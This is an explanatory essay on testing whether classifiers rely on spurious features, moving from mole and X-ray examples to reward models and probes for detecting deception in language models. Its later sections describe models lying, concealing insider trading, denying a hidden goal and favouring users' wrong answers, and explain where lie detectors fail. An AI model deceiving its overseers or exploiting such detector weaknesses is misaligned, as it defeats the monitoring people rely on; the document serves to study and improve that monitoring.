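Suppose dermatologists at the training clinic rate 80% of moles with irregular borders as suspicious, while those at a second clinic follow stricter guidelines and rate only 60% of them as suspicious. A model has learned to recognize irregular borders. Of 200 such moles from the second clinic, 120 are labeled suspicious, compared with the 160 expected at the training clinic's rate, which gives a test statistic of 50. The test therefore rejects the feature, even though irregular borders are a true cause of the label, since the dermatologists look at them.

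Relabelling a sample can identify this problem. The training clinic's dermatologists rate the 200 photographs again, without seeing the earlier labels or knowing where each photograph came from. If they rate about 160 as suspicious, the change of guidelines explains the rejection. If they rate 140 as suspicious, the change explains about half of the fall. If they rate only about 120 as suspicious, the cause is something else, perhaps the moles themselves. Mixing in some photographs from the training data shows whether the dermatologists' standards have changed since they labelled that data.

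This rejection is still useful because it shows the developer that the mole classifier has learned the first clinic's standard for "suspicious". Castro and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained on manual outlines of brain tumours learns to copy one particular annotation process, which may differ from the true anatomy. The mole classifier may need a new threshold at the second clinic, but it doesn't need to stop using borders.

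A difference in who enters the dataset can look similar. Castro and colleagues note that patients usually have a biopsy only if a visual examination raises suspicion. A clinic that refers patients more readily will have more harmless moles in its biopsy data, so any visible sign of cancer will be followed by a positive result less often, even if every label is correct. Comparing the clinics' referral rules would reveal this, but relabelling wouldn't.

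### When the label has an unmeasured cause

A genuine cause can also have an unstable relation to the label if it acts together with a cause that nobody recorded. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, express this with a formula. If U is the unmeasured cause, then in environment e

P_e(Y | Z) = Σ_u P(Y | Z, u) · P_e(u | Z).

The first factor is the label mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the unmeasured cause among examples with a given value of Z, which can differ between environments.

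Suppose a gene variant leads to a disease in 80% of carriers who smoke and 20% of those who don't. If half the carriers in the training data smoke, 50% of carriers have the disease. In a region where only 10% of carriers smoke, 26% have it. With 200 carriers from that region, the test statistic is about 46, so the test rejects the variant although it causes the disease in the same way in both places. This can happen even if the two causes don't interact. Zuo and Wang show that if the outcome is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise, a change in the average of the unobserved cause shifts the outcome for every value of the observed one.

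Interactions can harm a predictor more because they can reverse a relation. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) simulates a biomarker whose high values indicate a disease in one group of patients and whose low values indicate it in another. A predictor that used only the biomarker was trained on data where 40% of patients belonged to the second group. It did worse than chance when that group made up more than about 80% of the patients it was tested on. A predictor that was also given each patient's group was as accurate as the best possible one.

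Researchers can check a suspected cause by recording it for a sample of cases and repeating the test within each group it defines. In the gene example, the rates are 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers in both regions, so the change disappears within each group. Blaas and colleagues prove that this check works for a variable that causes both the disease and the biomarker, provided only that variable's distribution changes.

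That proviso matters because grouping can also make a shortcut look stable. Suppose each Colored MNIST environment mixed images from two colouring procedures, with e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, in different proportions. If we group the images by procedure, colour's relation to the label within each group is the same in every environment. But unlike smoking, which is a cause of the disease, the colouring procedure is not a cause of the label. Judging whether a variable is a plausible cause requires knowledge of the subject.

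Blaas and colleagues suggest partially checking this by comparing how common the disease is within each group across environments. They did this for heart recordings from four age groups, and the rates stayed roughly constant as the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. But they had created these environments by sampling patients according to age, which practically guarantees that result. Data from a second hospital would be a harder test. Giving the model each patient's age improved its performance only slightly, and not for every diagnosis.

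### Features that are needed but not sufficient

Some features are part of the correct rule but determine the label only in combination with others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these from irrelevant features using two probabilities:

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that changing the feature would change the label.
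- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

The name "Spielberg" in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because replacing it leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency. If a premise describes a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and nobody could determine the label if "not" were blanked out, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. They admit that this may make every feature of language spurious, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

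One of their synthetic tasks shows why such a feature can fail Li and Xie's test. Each input is a sequence of symbols, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two symbols are identical, or the symbol 2 appears in the sequence. If half the sequences start with an identical pair, independently of whether they contain a 2, then 50% of the sequences with a 2 have label 1. If only 20% start with an identical pair, that share rises to 80%. The 2's relation to the label has changed, even though the rule is the same and a model must still check for a 2 to follow it.

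Rejecting a model that looks only for the 2 would be reasonable, but the remedy is to teach it the other half of the rule, since removing the feature does harm. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from a language model's internal representation, the model's accuracy on the hardest group of sentence pairs fell sharply. Removing a planted "!!", which was irrelevant to the task, had little effect.

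Editing out a feature such as "not" doesn't show whether a model relies on it alone either, because a good model's prediction should often change when "not" disappears. A developer needs sentences that contain "not" but have different labels, and those sentences must differ in other ways too, which may be why the model fails. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the first does not entail the second. RoBERTa classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from the challenge set HANS, which uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. A rejection on HANS could therefore result from unfamiliar grammar as well as from reliance on shared words. Repeating the test on high-overlap pairs with familiar grammar helps to separate the two causes.

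### When an unstable feature is still worth using

A rejection shows that one fixed way of using the feature won't suit every environment. The feature may still be worth keeping, because it may carry information about a cause that nobody can measure.

Zuo and Wang use a linear model to illustrate how an unstable non-cause can help prediction in some environments and hurt it in others. The outcome is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise. Another variable, X, has no effect on the outcome. It equals the unobserved cause minus the observed one, plus its own noise. Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. The best linear prediction from the observed cause alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise with variance 2 to X, the same predictor's error rises to 2, so X no longer helps. If the added noise has variance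 6, the error rises to 3.

Environment-adaptive covariate selection is a method for inferring the kind of environment from its inputs and choosing which variables to use for prediction. It fits a separate predictor for each set of variables and learns, from many training environments, which set works best for given properties of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. Choosing a set for a new environment requires only unlabeled inputs.

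The gains on real data were modest. For hourly bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment, the method's mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on all four weather variables. Invariant causal prediction found no stable causes and had an error of 47.44. A method that adjusted every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.37. On census data about income, the error fell only from 0.6165 to 0.6140.

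No method that uses only unlabeled inputs can distinguish extra noise in the unobserved cause from extra noise in X, however much data it has, because both have exactly the same effect on the observed inputs. Yet X becomes more useful in the first case and less useful in the second. The approach also needs training environments where X fails, because otherwise it can't learn when to drop X. An environment where Li and Xie's test has rejected a feature could serve as one.

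### Why a pass does not show that a feature is causal

Li and Xie's Proposition 1 states that *some* validation environment exists for a spurious feature. Under their assumptions, a feature with no validation environment would therefore not be spurious. A pass is much weaker evidence because it concerns a single environment. Although one environment can be enough to show that a relation is not constant, no finite number can establish that it is constant everywhere.

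A shortcut can pass the test because the new environment didn't change its relation to the label, as when the second hospital also took its X-rays after inserting chest tubes. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when such a change was less likely. For example, 100 shortcuts and 100 true features might be tested in an environment that changes the relation for only 30 of the shortcuts. If the test detects 90% of real changes and has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 70 shortcuts and 95 true features pass. A feature that passes then has a 42% chance of being a shortcut, down from 50% before the test. If the environment had changed the relation for 90 of the shortcuts, the chance would be 16%.

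Running the test on a model known to use a particular shortcut can show whether the environment can expose that shortcut. For Colored MNIST, the model could be a rule that predicts from colour alone. If that rule also passes, the environment provides no evidence about whether the real model uses colour.

A pass can be less reassuring than a rejection, because the test can miss a real change when the sample is small. Suppose a model's predictions for one class are right 80% of the time in training and 78% of the time in the new environment. With 200 examples from each, the feature passes, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 6. With 5,000 examples from each, the test rejects, but the interval includes only falls of less than 4 points.

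Opposite changes can also cancel out when the model uses a mixture of features. Suppose a model classifies half its X-rays by a mark from the scanner and the other half, which have no mark, by the presence of a chest tube. Each cue is right 80% of the time in training. At a new hospital, the mark is right 90% of the time and the tube 70%. The model is still right 80% of the time overall, so its feature will usually pass however large the sample is, even though both cues are shortcuts and the accuracy of both has changed. Testing the X-rays with and without a mark separately would reveal the changes, as would editing one cue at a time.

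### What several passes support

Passing in several environments is better evidence if those environments differ in ways that could change the feature's relation to the label. Consider again a shortcut that each environment has a 30% chance of exposing. If three environments are independent in this respect, three passes reduce the probability that the feature is a shortcut from 50% to 28%. But if the three hospitals use the same scanner and procedures, so that either all of them change the relation or none does, the probability is still 41%, hardly lower than after one pass.

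Even a pass in varied environments isn't direct evidence that a feature is causal, since some non-causal features also have a stable relation to the label. A developer can claim that the feature's relation to the label changed by no more than a stated amount in the environments tested. That may be enough if those environments resemble the ones where people will use the model.

Li and Xie give no format for reporting a pass, but a reader would need the following to judge one:

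- **The environments.** Where and when the data came from, why the developer chose them, and all the environments tried, including any in which the feature failed.
- **The suspected shortcuts.** Which ones changed their relation to the label in each environment, by how much, and which ones nobody checked.
- **The labels.** Whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, how common each label was, and whether the same people or rules produced the labels.
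- **The size of the change.** The number of examples in each predicted class, the estimated change in P(Y | Z) and its confidence interval.
- **The smallest detectable shift.** The smallest change that the test would have detected with, say, 90% probability.

For the model whose accuracy went from 80% to 78% with 200 examples from each environment, the smallest detectable fall is about 14 percentage points. If a fall of 10 points would make the model unsafe to use, the developer needs about 400 examples from each environment before a pass is good evidence against a fall that large.

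## Does the test work for language-model classifiers, probes and reward models?

The definition of a validation environment doesn't depend on images, so it also applies to models that classify text. The label can be whether a reply is deceptive or sycophantic (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). The learned feature can be the topic, style, length or method used to generate the examples. Suppose every sycophantic reply in a training set answers a user who wants reassurance, and every honest reply answers a user who doesn't. A classifier that only recognizes users who want reassurance will get a perfect score on held-out data. Testing it on conversations in which such users get honest replies would reveal the problem, because it would label those replies sycophantic.

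The test needs a small adjustment for reward models because each label belongs to a pair of answers. A reward model gives each answer a score r, which developers use to train chatbots. They train the reward model itself on pairs of answers, so that the answer human raters preferred scores higher. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). The predicted class is the answer with the higher score, and Li and Xie's test would compare how often raters chose that answer in each environment.

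Whether length is spurious here depends on the label. If raters choose long answers because they are long, length causes the label "preferred by raters" but not the label "correct".

### Two features that always occur together

A study of "feature strength" from August 2026 tested what a classifier learns when two features are perfectly correlated in training. In one example, every training passage was either Spanish text containing code or English prose. The study then tested the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English text containing code. A classifier that has learned to recognize Spanish puts the Spanish prose in the same class as the Spanish training passages, while one that has learned to recognize code puts the English text containing code there.

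The training data fit both rules equally well, so either feature could be the spurious one. The table shows what happens to each if Spanish code has label 1 in training.

| What label 1 should mean | P(Y = 1 given Spanish), training → missing combinations | P(Y = 1 given code), training → missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Is in Spanish | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

The same passages are a validation environment for language if the developer wants to detect code, and for code if the developer wants to detect Spanish. The intended label determines which feature is spurious, so someone has to decide what the label means before annotators label the new passages. If half the annotators took the label to mean code and half took it to mean Spanish, both probabilities would fall to 0.5, and the test would reject both features.

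The study used 37 binary features of text, including language, jargon, capital letters, sycophancy and lying. For 663 pairs of features, the researchers could build passages with all four combinations of values. They trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. One AI model wrote the passages and another checked that they had the right features.

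The main experiments compared fine-tuned classifiers with probes, both based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until it outputs the right class. A probe is a linear classifier fitted to the unchanged model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a passage.

The score for each contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier followed one feature over the other in the missing combinations. Each feature can be given a single strength, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' strengths approximates the score of their contest. Strengths estimated with one pair left out correctly predicted that pair's winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

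For probes, a short calculation explains most of this. Suppose that having feature A shifts the average activations by a and lacking it shifts them by −a, and that feature B does the same with b. The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −a − b, so the probe measures position along the direction a + b. A passage with A but not B is at a − b, and its score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

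The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more. What the developer meant by the label doesn't enter the calculation.

Language and leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is bad for safety classifiers, because a classifier trained to detect lying is likely to rely instead on almost any other feature that accompanies lying in the training data. Making the weaker feature more blatant, for example by making every sentence of a passage false, changed which feature the probes relied on in only one of 663 comparisons. It affected fine-tuned models more, but usually not enough to change which feature they relied on when the original result was clear.

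Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped fine-tuned models in most cases, and in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. Probes barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the activations.

An AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The authors give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, but think that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. Their biggest concern is that the AI that wrote the false passages may have given them a recognizable style, in which case the contests measured the strength of that style as well as the strength of lying.

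### The coin at the end of the level

An older example of the same problem comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far end in training, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin after training, and the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

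Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues reported in 2023 that their agent could solve the CoinRun problem without any reward information from the new levels. Levels without rewards can show that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designers want the agent to reach, so a method like this needs a further assumption to choose between them.

### Deception probes under changed conditions

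Early results for deception probes looked excellent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on simple role-play and on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

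Like a drop in accuracy, a lower AUROC in a new environment doesn't prove that the relation between score and label has changed. But if higher scores meant a higher probability of deception in training, an AUROC clearly below 0.5 does prove it, because a change in the mix of scores can't push the AUROC below 0.5 while that relation holds.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found several AUROCs far below 0.5. They asked language models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant.

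In these data, the system prompt (the instructions before the conversation) predicts the label perfectly. They therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, which removes that cue. Three more datasets reverse other correlations that may hold in a probe's training data:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
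- **Character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
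|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
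| New probe, including prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All these probes except the new one reversed the ranking on the compliance data, so this dataset is a validation environment for what they had learned. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising because its training data include true answers that break an instruction, so its 0.98 with the same prompt is better evidence. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on likelihood, belief and compliance but scored only 0.17 with the same prompt, so it had a problem that the other three tests did not reveal.

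Which probe to reject also depends on the intended label. Someone who thinks a model playing a conspiracy theorist isn't lying would label these answers differently and might reject the new probe instead.

Fine-tuning a whole model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings where open models contradicted their own earlier beliefs or denied abilities they had. Fine-tuning on half the types of lie raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but the AUROC on the other types reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Detectors transferred best between similar settings, such as two kinds of claimed inability.

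This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the reversed rankings. The labels were also uncertain, since about 25% of them changed when another AI model reviewed them with more information. If the label errors differ between settings, even a perfect lie detector's relation to the label would appear unstable.

A test that changes only the topic can miss a spurious feature. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) changed the type of falsehood. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on five other types.

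The best counter-evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who built 163,016 training transcripts in which several obvious cues don't predict the label. In many transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or a deceptive answer, and the data include both "yes" and "no" replies after each kind of answer. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length.

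They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other lying. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and no feature of the text can explain this, because the text was identical. The probe could have reacted to some other difference between the models, but the probes also separated a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that *Did you lie?* (2026) had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger and more varied training data may explain why these probes worked.

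### Reward models and edited answers

A developer can test a reward model by editing one property of an answer and checking whether the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because the language model had written both versions, differences in score were less likely to reflect traces of the rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property.

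The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. Averaged over the five properties, the correlation between having more of the property and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon's correlation with human choices was lower in the edited pairs than in the training data. The edited pairs are therefore a validation environment for jargon, but different people judged the two sets, so different standards could explain part of the change.

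The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in both sets, so vagueness would probably pass the test, even though the reward models clearly gave it more weight than people did. The test can detect this excess weight only if it uses the reward model's own choice as the feature.

School mathematics avoids the problem of changing standards, because the style of a solution doesn't affect whether it is correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to score a correct solution above a wrong one, first when the correct solution was about 171 words long and then when it was padded to about 477. An older model did much better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse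 when it was padded, apparently because they had learned to prefer shorter solutions instead.

Fein and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that each reward model had previously got right. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Some of these errors may come from selecting only questions the model had got right, since a model that was right by luck can fail after any edit. Testing a neutral change to the user's message would show how many. The effect was most serious in the oldest model, which favoured the suggested answer 60% of the time when it was correct and 63% when it was wrong.

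A shortcut planted in the training data can make a reward model's worst-case accuracy about the same as that of random scores. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) linked the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers in training. The ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.49 for random scores.

#### Shortcuts in RewardBench2

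Benchmarks for reward models can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* searched each of the six parts of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, for patterns associated with the label:

- In the "Focus" part, nine of the ten top patterns concerned properties such as length and formatting, mostly of the rejected answers.
- In the "Safety" part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and never occurred with the other label.
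- In the "Math" part, an opening in the style of a teacher was associated with the preferred answer.
- In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant.

Without the editing test, these are only correlations in the data, and some may not be spurious. For example, refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a good reward model's score should depend partly on whether the response is a refusal.

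In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters usually chose the answer with a list, but in Focus, formatting was more typical of rejected answers. Focus could therefore still be a validation environment for list formatting, if what counts as a good answer is the same in both datasets.

### When the missing combination barely exists

If all the lies in a deception detector's training data came from role-play, a developer needs to test it on honest answers in role-play and lies outside it. The honest answers are easy to produce, but real lies are rare and hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception that such a test requires.

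The substitutes also have problems. A model playing a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop that identity, so labelling its answers as lies might be a mistake. Fine-tuning a model to lie may teach it only a reflex, and *Did you lie?* mentions the related concern that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If the labels come from the model's written reasoning, any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention is labelled honest, so a detector that only recognizes explicit talk of deceiving would look perfect.

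Synthetic examples can also introduce a new shortcut. If a generator produces only the deceptive half of a dataset, the generator's style predicts the label. Using the same generator for both halves removes that cue, and Hollinsworth and colleagues mixed transcripts from different origins to avoid the same problem. But removing the cue doesn't show that the synthetic lies resemble real ones.

A developer who can produce only one of the two missing combinations can add it to the training data. In the feature-strength study, this was enough for the classifier to get the other combination right in 69% of pairs. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying, for which developers would most need this method to work.

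Known incidents are another source, but a collection of confirmed lies has only one label, like a test set that contains only landbirds. Comparing P(Y | Z) would therefore reject any detector that missed even one lie. The developer can instead compare the share of lies that the detector catches.

Even a few cases can reveal a large change in the share of lies a detector catches. If it catches 190 of 200 held-out lies but only 4 of 12 real ones, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. The held-out result is then a poor guide to real lies, though this doesn't prove that the detector relies on a shortcut, since the real lies may just be subtler. Twelve cases can provide only much weaker evidence that the share hasn't changed. Even if the detector caught all 12, its true detection rate on real lies could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence.
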